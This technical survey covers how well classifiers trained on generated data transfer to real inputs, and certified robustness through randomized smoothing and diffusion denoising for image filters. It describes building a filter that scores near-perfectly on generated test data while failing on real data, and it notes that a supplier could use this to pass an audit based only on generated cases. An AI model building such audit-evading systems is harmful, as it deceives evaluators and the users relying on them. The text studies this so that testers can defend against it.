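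How well the developer can check the density ratio depends largely on whether they can sort inputs into a manageable number of kinds. If reviewers sort 1,000 randomly chosen real requests and find no kind that the generator lacks, then such kinds make up less than 0.3% of real requests, with 95% confidence. This check treats all requests of one kind as interchangeable, so it would miss a gap within "slang". The reviewers could also label the same 1,000 requests, and the company could run the filter on them. If the filter made no mistakes, its real failure rate would be below 0.3% with the same confidence. That is better than the 0.8% from the transfer bound and needs no assumption about the generator. The transfer bound is therefore useful mainly when people can recognise the kind of a real input far more easily than they can establish its correct label.

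## Proofs that generated data alone can be insufficient

The density-ratio bound adds the full probability of the uncovered region to the error, as if the classifier failed on every input there. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a classifier can fail this badly while classifying generated data almost perfectly. They consider two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and assume that real and generated data follow the same labelling rule, so wrong labels cannot cause the failure.

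### How much of the real distribution the generator covers

Let η(x) be the probability that the correct label of input x is "harmful". No classifier has a lower error than the Bayes classifier, y*, which always picks the more likely label. A classifier's excess error is its error minus the Bayes classifier's error.

The generator may cover all of the real distribution, part of it or none of it. When it covers everything and the model class can represent the true rule, the learning rate depends on the density ratio. If the ratio has an upper limit, the bound on excess real error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n generated examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples. If only the average squared ratio is finite, the rate drops to n^(−1/8), and halving the bound takes 256 times as many.

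Odunlami and colleagues checked this case with points in the plane. Real points fell on a ring, and generated points fell on a disk that contained the ring. They trained the same small network on each kind of data, with 100 random seeds, and tested it on real points. The error fell at similar rates, but with small training sets the networks trained on generated data varied much more from seed to seed, since few of the generated points may land on the ring by chance. Odunlami and colleagues therefore advise developers to plan for many more generated examples than the number of real ones they would need.

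Full coverage is a strong condition for images. Some generators, such as generative adversarial networks, turn a short list of random numbers into a picture, so their outputs probably form a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Real photographs can lie just off that surface. Diffusion models may give some probability to every image, so it is less clear whether they lack full coverage.

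### Nearly perfect on generated data, wrong elsewhere

The bad classifier, ỹ, matches the Bayes classifier everywhere except in the uncovered region, where it gives the opposite answer. Generated inputs fall in that region with probability zero, so ỹ has the same error on generated data as the Bayes classifier. In the uncovered region, it has the highest error any classifier could have.

A trained model can only approximate ỹ. Suppose the model class contains a classifier h that disagrees with ỹ on at most a share ε of generated inputs and at most a share ε of real ones. Replacing ỹ with h changes each error rate by at most ε. The generated error of h is therefore within ε of the best possible, and its error in the uncovered region is within ε of the worst possible. If the generator misses the real distribution entirely, then

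err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(y*) + ε, and err_P(h) ≥ 1 − err_P(y*) − ε.

When every input has one certain label, the Bayes error is zero and the real error can come arbitrarily close to 100%. With partial coverage, only the uncovered region is affected, such as the 5% of real requests that mixed languages in the earlier example.

A filter can fail this way even when the Wasserstein distance is small. The earlier filter that switched its answer between 0 and 0.01 was wrong on every real input, and it would still be wrong on all of them if the gap were far smaller.

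A developer could build such a classifier from two ordinary parts, a good classifier and a detector that distinguishes generated inputs from real ones. The combination gives the good classifier's answer when the detector labels an input "generated" and the opposite answer when it labels the input "real". It is therefore wrong on a generated input, or right on a real one, only if one of the parts makes a mistake. If each part errs on 1% of inputs of either type, the combination fails on at most 2% of generated inputs and at least 98% of real ones. Nearly the worst case can therefore occur even when the supports are not perfectly separate.

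A test that uses only answers on generated inputs cannot distinguish ỹ from the Bayes classifier, because the two agree on every generated input with probability one. Collecting more generated test cases or holding some out for validation does not help. A test that also alters the generated inputs may move them outside the generator's support and detect the reversal.

The theorem shows that a flexible enough class contains a bad classifier, not that training will find it. Many classifiers fit the generated data equally well, and which one training finds depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

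Odunlami and colleagues measured how training behaves as the generated distribution gradually moves away from the real one, starting with identical distributions in the plane. When they moved it across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training set and error on real data jumped from the Bayes rate to chance almost in a single step. At a shift of about 0.225, error ranged from the Bayes rate to chance across runs. When they moved it along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training set, and the median error stayed well below chance even after the distributions no longer overlapped, though runs still varied widely.

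The worst case was then constructed deliberately by adding real points with inverted labels to the generated training set. The resulting network's error was within 0.17 percentage points of the Bayes error on generated data and within 0.16 points of the worst possible error on real data.

### Labels that defeat any learning method

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published impossibility theorems that reach a related conclusion. They fixed the learning method and looked for labels on which it fails, rather than fixing the labels and looking for a bad classifier. The method can be any algorithm that receives labelled generated examples and unlabelled real ones.

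Their proof extends the earlier example of alternating inputs, in which the developer's data fitted two rules equally well, one labelling every real input harmful and the other labelling them all harmless. Any classifier the algorithm returns labels each real input correctly under one rule and incorrectly under the other, so its real error rates under the two rules add up to 1. Therefore, for every algorithm and every sample size, the real error is at least ½ with probability at least ½ under at least one of the rules.

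This can happen when the HΔH divergence is tiny, as in that example, or when the divergence is large but one classifier in the class does well on both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs both a small divergence and a good joint classifier, and that a shared labelling rule can't replace either.

A developer who has unlabelled real inputs might instead give more weight to the generated examples that resemble them. Ben-David and colleagues show that this reweighting can make a classifier much better or much worse. Suppose generated inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are harmful except those between 0.97 and 0.99. Real inputs all lie between 0.99 and 1. Each available classifier flags every input below some cut-off.

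The best threshold for the generated data is 0.97, which misclassifies only the top 1% of generated inputs. If the real inputs are harmful, this threshold misclassifies all of them, while reweighting moves it to 1, which classifies them all correctly. If the real inputs are harmless, the results are reversed. The developer's data look the same in both cases. As stated, the harmless case violates the shared labelling rule, but both cases satisfy it if the real and generated inputs alternate above 0.99.

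Even when generated data covers the real distribution, learning from it can require many examples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates a later result by Ben-David and Urner for a finite set of N possible inputs. In their setting, the density ratio never exceeds 2, and the developer knows that either "always harmful" or "always harmless" is correct on all real inputs. A single labelled real example would be enough to tell which. Without one, reaching error ε with probability 1 − δ takes at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) generated and unlabelled real examples combined. With a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 775,000 examples. The algorithm more or less needs a real input to also appear among the labelled generated ones. The faster rates for covered distributions require a model class that can learn the true rule from far fewer examples.

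### Limits on how fast answers and labels change

The bad classifier has to reverse its answer between a generated input and a real one that may be very close to it. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how fast such changes can happen. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, which is positive when it answers "harmful", and let f*(x) = log(η(x)/(1 − η(x))) be the true log-odds of that label. Suppose that f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance and f* by at most L*. Around each generated input x that the classifier labels as the Bayes classifier would, draw a ball of radius

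r(x) = min( |f(x)|/L_f , |f*(x)|/L* ).

The classifier's score cannot reach zero within the first distance, so its answer stays the same. The true log-odds cannot reach zero within the second, so the likelier label doesn't change either. The classifier and the Bayes classifier agree at the centre of each ball, so they agree throughout it. The classifier's excess error on real data is therefore at most the share of real inputs outside all the balls. If the balls cover the whole real distribution, the classifier is optimal on real data, even if the generator never produces a real input.

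For example, suppose a generated request has a score of 2 and L_f is 4. The classifier's part of the radius is then 2/4 = 0.5. If the true probability of "harmful" is 95%, the true log-odds are 2.94, and with L* = 10 the label's part is 2.94/10 = 0.29. The ball's radius is the smaller of the two, 0.29.

The developer can calculate only the 0.5, which is a per-input certificate for the generated request. The correct label could still change 0.3 away. Finding the 0.29 requires the true label probability at the request and a limit on how fast it changes nearby, including where the developer has no labels. If the developer knew both, they could estimate the share outside the balls from unlabelled real inputs. The theorem also assumes that both labels have at least some minimum probability at every input. If labels are certain, the log-odds are infinite, and the natural substitute for the label's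 part is the distance to the nearest input of the other class, which the developer doesn't know either.

To test the bound, Odunlami and colleagues placed generated points in a disk of radius 1 and real points in the ring around it, out to radius 1.1. They trained small networks with different values of L_f on correctly labelled generated points and mislabelled real ones. For each value, they looked for the network with the highest real error that stayed accurate on generated data. In this set-up, the label's part of the radius equals a point's distance from the class boundary, up to a cap. It shrinks to zero at the boundary, so the real points nearest the boundary get no guarantee, even if the network changes very slowly.

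Odunlami and colleagues also prove a version that uses the Wasserstein distance W. With perfect training on generated data, the excess real error is at most √(2LW), where L combines the limits on the classifier and on the label probabilities. A small enough distance therefore guarantees a small excess error, but keeping the bound to 1% requires LW to be at most 0.00005. A tighter limit on the classifier reduces L but also makes the true rule harder to fit, which may worsen the bound. They consider this version very pessimistic and recommend the one with balls.

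### Photographs and their generated counterparts

Odunlami and colleagues next asked whether current image generators come close to the worst case. They took 10,400 photographs from ImageNet, 1,300 from each of four classes of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and the captions served as prompts for four generators. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set. HunyuanImage 3.0 was more expensive to run and produced only 1,000 images, bringing the total to 32,200 generated images.

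A detector built on V-JEPA, a vision model whose training data did not include ImageNet, separated real images from generated ones almost perfectly for all four generators. Training on correctly labelled generated images and real images with inverted labels then produced a classifier with an error of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. By the total variation bound, a gap that large requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.99 between the two sets of images.

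The bad classifier mostly reflects the detector's accuracy, since anyone with a good detector and a good classifier can build one. How much the result reveals about the generators depends on which features the detector uses. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that some detectors partly recognise file compression. In GenImage, a large benchmark for detecting generated images, the real images are ImageNet photographs saved as JPEG files, which discard some detail, and the generated images are uncompressed. A detector trained on one part of GenImage correctly identified 80.5% of uncompressed face photographs as real. Light JPEG compression raised that to 94.8%, and heavy compression raised it to 100%. Detectors also used image size. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in compression and size, average accuracy across generators rose by more than 11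 percentage points.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a collection of real and generated faces in which every real image used one JPEG compression table and every generated image used another. A program could separate the two groups without reading any pixels. Odunlami and colleagues also took their photographs from ImageNet, so compression may explain part of their detector's accuracy unless they saved all the images the same way.

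Any such trace is enough for the theorem, even if the difference between real and generated images has no practical importance. The kind of difference matters more in ordinary training. A trace that appears in every generated image is the same for cats and bears, so it contains no information about the label, and there is no obvious reason for training to make the classifier's answer depend on it. Saving all the images in the same format could also remove it. Differences that vary with the label are more dangerous. If a generator always puts its bears in snow, a classifier can learn to recognise snow, and its error on real images will rise even if no one inverts a label.

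### What ordinary training produces

Odunlami and colleagues note that a normal training run would almost certainly never produce their bad classifier. They trained 90 architectures from 14 families on generated images alone and tested each on held-out generated and real images. For each generator, real error rose roughly linearly with generated error. The correlation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92). They attribute the pattern to the tendencies of neural networks, because the data alone cannot explain it if the supports are mostly separate. It is not yet known why networks perform so much better than the worst case.

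This agrees with older evidence on shifts between real datasets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on a new distribution often followed accuracy on the original one very closely. With rescaled accuracies, r² was 0.995 across 1,060 models for a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, and 0.984 across 162 models for satellite images from later years. General bounds based on distance allow far more scatter. However, the trend can fail. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

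The trend can reverse, with models that do better on the original data doing worse on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this when it trained models on digits whose colour was weakly related to the label and added many wrong labels. Accuracy on the original and shifted data still rose together when there were few wrong labels. In a similar experiment on satellite images, the reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Generated datasets can combine wrong labels with misleading features, so a developer shouldn't assume that the 90-architecture result holds for them.

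A high correlation also doesn't show how large the real error is. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on images from 13 generators and tested each network on real images and on new images from its own generator. The networks were trained normally, with no inverted labels.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on generated test images | Accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|---|
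| ImageNet photographs | not applicable | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.6% | 28.2% |
| FLUX-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| SDXL Turbo | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The three generators with the highest accuracy on generated test data gave the three lowest accuracies on real data, so a developer who used generated test scores to choose between generators would have picked one of the worst. This is consistent with the correlation that Odunlami and colleagues found, because they compared different architectures trained on images from the same generator. Scores on one generator's images may rank architectures fairly well, but the developer needs labelled real data to estimate the slope and intercept of the line that predicts real error from generated error.

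The proofs show that a good score on generated data does not by itself imply a good score on real data when the model class is flexible and the generated data leaves part of the real distribution uncovered. A valid guarantee also needs something else, such as real labels or a justified limit on how fast answers and labels change. The proofs give no probability that a particular trained model is bad, so they are weak evidence against a model from an ordinary training run. They matter more when a model's tester does not trust its builder. A supplier who knew that an auditor would use only generated cases could use the same inverted-label method to build a filter that passes the audit and then fails in use.

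A few labelled real inputs would expose the most extreme failures. A classifier with a real error of 99.25% would almost certainly misclassify the first real photograph it was tested on. Failures confined to a small region that the generated data doesn't cover are harder to catch. If a filter fails on 5% of real requests, the company needs 59 randomly chosen real requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and many more if failures are rarer.

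## Certificates computed for one input at a time

The guarantee that Odunlami and colleagues recovered needs a limit on how fast a classifier's score can change between nearby inputs. For a large neural network, the exact limit is intractable to compute, and computable limits are usually too loose to help. Randomized smoothing avoids this by turning the network into a new classifier whose answers change slowly by construction. Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for the new classifier that gives each input its own radius.

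The method adds random noise to numbers, so it suits images better than text. Suppose the company also sells a filter for uploaded images.

### How randomized smoothing works

Call the company's trained network f. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f gives most often when the company adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε has standard deviation σ in each pixel.

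To certify one image x, the company takes four steps.

1. It runs f on a small batch of noisy copies, say 100, and notes the most common answer, A.
2. It runs f on a large fresh batch, say 100,000 copies, and counts how often f answers A. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards, because A won that batch.
3. It turns the count into a lower bound p on the true probability that f answers A under noise. The bound may be wrong with a small probability α, usually 0.1%.
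4. If p is above ½, it reports the answer A with radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound at α = 0.1% is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15. The radius measures straight-line distance between images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

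The certificate follows from a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and shifts by δ. The company knows only that f answers A on at least a share p of the original cloud, so it has to assume the worst about where the other answers lie. They do the most damage where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original, which for Gaussian noise is as far as possible in the direction of δ. In the worst case, f answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ and something else beyond it.

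Only position along δ now matters, which reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the original cloud. After the shift it is closer by the length of δ, so f still answers A with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so σΦ⁻¹(p) is the radius. In the example, a change of size 1.0 leaves A with at least Φ(2.29 − 2) ≈ 61% of the vote. The argument resembles the density-ratio bounds on real error, except that the company knows both distributions exactly because it makes the noise itself. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be proved from the votes alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary would change its answer just beyond this one.

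The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only 0.99993, so the radius is 3.81σ, or 1.91 at σ = 0.5. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

The certificate covers g, not f, so the company has to deploy the noisy vote as well. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to force abstention even within the certified radius by finding a change that leaves A barely ahead, so the company has to decide whether its filter blocks or passes an image when the vote is inconclusive.

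### An unchanged answer can still be wrong

The theorem allows f to be any function, even a network trained on images with inverted labels. The 0.1% error allowance covers only the randomness in sampling the noise. If the company certifies 10,000 images, on average at most 10 will get a radius that is too large.

A broken filter that calls every image "harmless" gets a unanimous vote on every input, so its certified radius is always the maximum, 1.91. On harmful images, the certificate guarantees only that the filter will keep giving the wrong answer under small changes to the image.

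Certified accuracy takes correctness into account, but it is a claim about a population of images, so the company has to measure it on labelled real images. The result is subject to sampling error. For example, the 49% that Cohen and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 53%.

Suppose instead that the company measures the filter's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on generated images, and that it is 85% on studio-style pictures and 45% on phone snapshots. If the generator produces nine studio-style pictures for every snapshot, the company measures 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 45% = 81%. If customers upload equal numbers of each, the true figure is 65%. Wrong labels can inflate the result further, because a robust but wrong prediction counts as a success when the label is wrong in the same way.

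Unlabelled real images can partly fill this gap, because computing a radius takes no label. If only 60% of a sample of customers' images get a radius of at least 1.0, certified accuracy at that radius can't exceed 60% on the sample, whatever the labels are. The company could run this check on its traffic before paying anyone to label it.

A certificate at a generated image also covers any real image within its radius. Smoothing can therefore show that the classifier's prediction stays constant within the ball in Odunlami and colleagues' theorem, but not that the true label does.

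### Generators as denoisers

Smoothing works well only if f can classify noisy images. In high dimensions, noisy images hardly overlap with clean ones, so a network trained on clean photographs has had no training on images like the noisy copies it must label for the vote. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy photographs. Denoised smoothing instead keeps an ordinary classifier and uses a second model to remove the noise before classification.

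Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Such a model learns to remove noise of many strengths from training images of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where x is the clean image and a smaller a means more noise. To remove smoothing noise of size σ, the developer picks the step at which σ² = (1 − a)/a, which gives a = 0.8 for σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale. The developer then multiplies the noisy image by √a, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

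The same proof applies because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another function f. The certificate is valid for the combined system even if the denoiser distorts images or invents things. Accuracy, however, depends heavily on the denoiser's quality. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10, each on a different range of noise, and measured an off-the-shelf classifier's accuracy on the denoised images.

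| Noise used to train the denoiser | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | Accuracy at σ = 0.5 | Accuracy at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Full range (standard training) | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained only on noise of 0.25 leaves the classifier little better than guessing when the noise is 0.5. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. Any certificate computed with this denoiser would still be valid, but few would be for correct answers.

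Making a denoised image more realistic can also make it harder to classify correctly. Carlini and colleagues compared a single denoising pass with the full step-by-step process. The full process produced sharper, more realistic images, but it adds fresh noise at each step and tends to fill in details that weren't in the original. Classifiers were more accurate on the blurry single-pass images. A step-by-step method that adds no fresh noise did better still. At σ = 0.5, one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 73.0%. The fresh noise was therefore a likely cause of the full process's lower accuracy.

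On ImageNet, the single-pass system reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. At radius 3, where smoothing needs heavy noise, it reached only 13.1%, while several older methods reached 20% or more. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser adds features of the wrong class when the noise is heavy.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the loss of accuracy to errors in estimating the noise. If the noise added to an image x is σε and the model's estimate is σε̂, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̂). It differs from the original by an error that scales with σ, and the classifier was not trained on such errors. To fix this, they search for the noise that most degrades the classifier's predictions after denoising and train the classifier on those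 cases.

In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) add a second round of noise. They denoise each noisy copy once, make about 21 copies of the result with milder noise, and average the predictions of a classifier trained to handle that noise. The classifier takes much less compute than the denoiser, so the extra copies add relatively little computation. Their abstract reports an improvement from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5 on ImageNet, but their results table lists earlier methods at 38.1% and 38.4%, so the gain is closer to 15 points than 17.

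A diffusion classifier uses a generative model to classify images. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) add noise to an image, have a diffusion model restore it once for each possible class, and choose the class that gives the best restoration. They prove a limit on how fast the resulting probabilities can change as the image changes. The limit depends on the noise schedule and on the model's outputs staying within the range of valid pixel values, and it holds even if the model restores images poorly.

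That first certificate is weak because its radius cannot exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156 in practice. Chen and colleagues then adapted the classifier to noisy images and applied randomized smoothing. With one existing diffusion model and no extra data, the adapted classifier reached certified accuracies of 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

### Results since 2025

All the certified accuracies below come from real ImageNet photographs.

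| Work | How the system copes with noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Network trained on noisy photographs | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Diffusion model as denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Denoiser, then a second round of noise | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Denoiser, with a classifier trained on its worst errors | 74% | 64% | 56% |

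Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures at radii 1.0 and 1.5, but they certified only 100 images. Their 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 66%, which includes the 53.0% from DiffSmooth. The two systems also use different classifiers.

The choice of classifier matters a lot. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) re-ran DiffSmooth with a smaller classifier and got 28.2% at radius 1.5. Their method trains one network to give similar internal representations to an image at neighbouring noise levels, so it needs no separate denoiser when in use. It reached 64.0%, 51.2% and 40.0% at the three radii. A smaller version of it certified an image in 6 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies, while their re-run of DiffSmooth took more than five and a half minutes.

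Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, train a second model to choose the amount of noise, σ, for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so it needs its own certificate. The researchers prove that smoothing remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and they formalized their proofs in the proof checker Lean. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. If the choice of σ = 0.5 is certified to radius 0.9 and the answer to radius 1.15, the final radius is 0.9. The error allowances of the two certificates add up.

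On ImageNet, this system reached 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%. In the same comparison, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at all three radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. At radius 2.0, however, it certified nothing, while the variable-σ version certified 17.0%.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a multi-step diffusion process that adapts to the input. It treats each step as a small, measured release of information about the image and uses tools from differential privacy to add up the releases.

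The largest reported gains come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, it also reports certified accuracy of 76.1% at radius 3.0, where earlier methods using that noise reached at most 10.2%. These radii measure the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. A radius calculated from an approximation is as strict as Cohen and colleagues' only if the calculation also allows for the error in the approximation, an allowance that a vote count on the actual network doesn't need. Anyone relying on such a figure should check that the calculation includes it.

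### When a generator defines the allowed changes

A radius in pixel distance covers small arbitrary changes, but it leaves out many ordinary ones. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel and can move an image much further than 1.15. Some researchers therefore use a generator to define which changes the certificate covers.

Let G(x, z) be a generator that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and returns a changed version of x, for instance the same scene in different light. The allowed changes to x are

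S(x) = {G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}.

Wong and Kolter (*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, 2020) learn G from pairs of original and changed images. They can then apply randomized smoothing to z, because the classifier's answer on G(x, z) is a function of z. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, 2022) feed the generator's output to the classifier and use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every z in a region at once.

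Either kind of proof shows that the filter gives the same answer for every image in S(x), but it doesn't cover a real change in lighting that produces an image outside S(x). In denoised smoothing, a bad denoiser lowers accuracy but leaves the stated radius valid. With a bad generator G, by contrast, the filter might be certified against "changes in lighting" on 90% of its test images, and real lighting could still change its answer on any of them.

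The company can test G on pairs of real images that it kept out of training. For each pair, it searches for the z that comes closest to reproducing the real change. An exact match is unlikely, so the company must accept some small distance t. If G comes within t on all of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the share of real changes that G fails to reproduce to within t is below 1%, with 95% confidence. To allow for the remaining gap, the certificate must also show that the answer stays the same within distance t of every image in S(x). The test pairs must come from the conditions in which the filter will work, because pairs from a photo studio would not include the effects of street lights at night.

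### Bounding the accuracy lost under a known shift

Smoothing can also directly support a claim about a whole population of inputs. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much accuracy a smoothed model can lose when its inputs move by a known average distance.

Their model doesn't take a vote. It adds noise to each input once and gives the network's answer on that single noisy copy. Let acc_P and acc_Q be this model's accuracy on real and generated data, and let W be the Wasserstein distance between them when each input is paired only with inputs of the same label. For Gaussian noise, the theorem gives

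|acc_P − acc_Q| ≤ ψ(W), where ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2 σ)) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

The model's chance of being right on an input is the share of that input's noise cloud on which the network gives the correct label. If two inputs have the same label and lie a distance d apart, these chances differ by at most ψ(d), the total variation distance between their noise clouds. When the real and generated inputs are paired as closely as possible, the difference in accuracy is therefore at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs. Since ψ rises ever more slowly as d grows, that average is at most ψ(W), where W is the average distance between paired inputs.

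The theorem puts no conditions on the network because the noise provides the smoothness. Earlier bounds of this sort needed a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and for deep networks that limit is enormous. The noise also makes total variation distance usable, because the noise distributions around nearby images overlap even if the images are never identical.

Suppose the noisy filter is right on 99.9% of generated images, σ is 0.5 and W is 0.05. Then ψ(W) is about 0.04, so the filter is right on at least 95.9% of real images. Doubling σ would halve the loss in guaranteed accuracy to about 2 percentage points, but the heavier noise would probably lower the 99.9%. Limiting the loss to 0.1 points at σ = 0.5 would require W to be at most about 0.00125. Like the conditional Wasserstein bound on robustness, this bound is therefore better suited to ordinary accuracy than to rare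 failures.

Kumar and colleagues' certificate takes little compute, however. Certifying a single image by vote can take 100,000 noisy copies. Their certificate needs roughly that many samples for a whole distribution, since one noisy copy per test image is enough.

They also apply the theorem to changes that are large in pixel distance. For a colour shift, they multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to three different powers, and measure the size of the change by those powers. The model adds noise to the powers rather than to individual pixels. For small hue shifts on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy was almost as high as the measured accuracy of a network trained with the same noise. The method requires that a shift by θ₁ followed by one by θ₂ equal a shift by θ₁ + θ₂. Many real changes, such as fog or a new camera angle, have no obvious description of this kind.

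The theorem fits best when the generator edits real inputs, as in the earlier example of patients' scans, because the average size of the edits is then an upper limit on W. If a hospital reports that average, an outside tester can measure the noisy model's accuracy on the edited scans and derive a minimum accuracy on the originals without seeing them. The tester has to trust that the edits left each diagnosis correct and that the originals represent the patients on whom the model will be used.

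Kumar and colleagues analyse a similar case in "unlearnable" datasets, which are real images with small alterations meant to make them useless for training. They measure the size of the alterations and derive a minimum accuracy on clean images for a model trained on the altered ones.

Images that a generator creates from scratch are much harder to fit into this form. Recolouring cannot turn a generated picture of a street into a real photograph of another street, so the distance between them under the colour measure is infinite. Pixel distance is finite but may be too large to help. Sehwag and colleagues measured an average distance of about 9 from generated CIFAR-10 images to their nearest real ones. If W were 9, limiting the loss of accuracy to 10 points would require noise with σ of about 36, which would make any picture with pixel values from 0 to 1 unrecognisable.

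The company could instead add noise to the features that a network extracts from each image, where real and generated images may lie closer together. The theorem still applies, but the company would need an upper limit on the average distance between features. Estimating that limit from samples works as poorly in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions as it does in pixel space.

Each of these uses also depends on the labels. Kumar and colleagues treat two inputs with different labels as infinitely far apart, so if the classes make up different shares of the generated and real images, the bound guarantees nothing until the company reweights the generated images to match the real shares. Mislabelled images are harder to handle. A harmless picture that the generator labelled "harmful" has to pair with a real harmful picture, which may look nothing like it, and every such pair raises the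 average distance.

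## Experiments that train robust image classifiers on generated images

In experiments, adding images that a generator creates from scratch to the training set has repeatedly made classifiers more robust on real photographs, even though the transfer bounds are too loose to be useful for such images. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real training images and 10,000 real test images in ten classes. Researchers train a generator on the training images and sample up to hundreds of millions of new ones. They then train a robust classifier on a mixture of real and generated images and evaluate it on the test images. Neither model is trained on the test images, and with 10,000 of them the score's margin of error is about one percentage point.

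### Two ways to train for robustness

In adversarial training, an attack searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's loss, and the network is then trained to label the altered image correctly. On CIFAR-10, the attack can usually change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten attack steps per image, so each training step takes about nine times as much compute. Adversarial training does not prove that the network is robust. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it.

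A Lipschitz-bounded network provides a proof through its design. Each layer is built so that its output never changes by more than its input does, and a chain of such layers has the same property. If an image moves by a distance r, the list of class scores also moves by at most r, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 · r. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

(highest score − second-highest score)/√2.

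For example, a lead of 0.2 gives a certified radius of 0.14, or 36/255, which is the radius most of these studies report. Computing it takes one pass through the network, whereas randomized smoothing has to classify thousands of noisy copies of the image.

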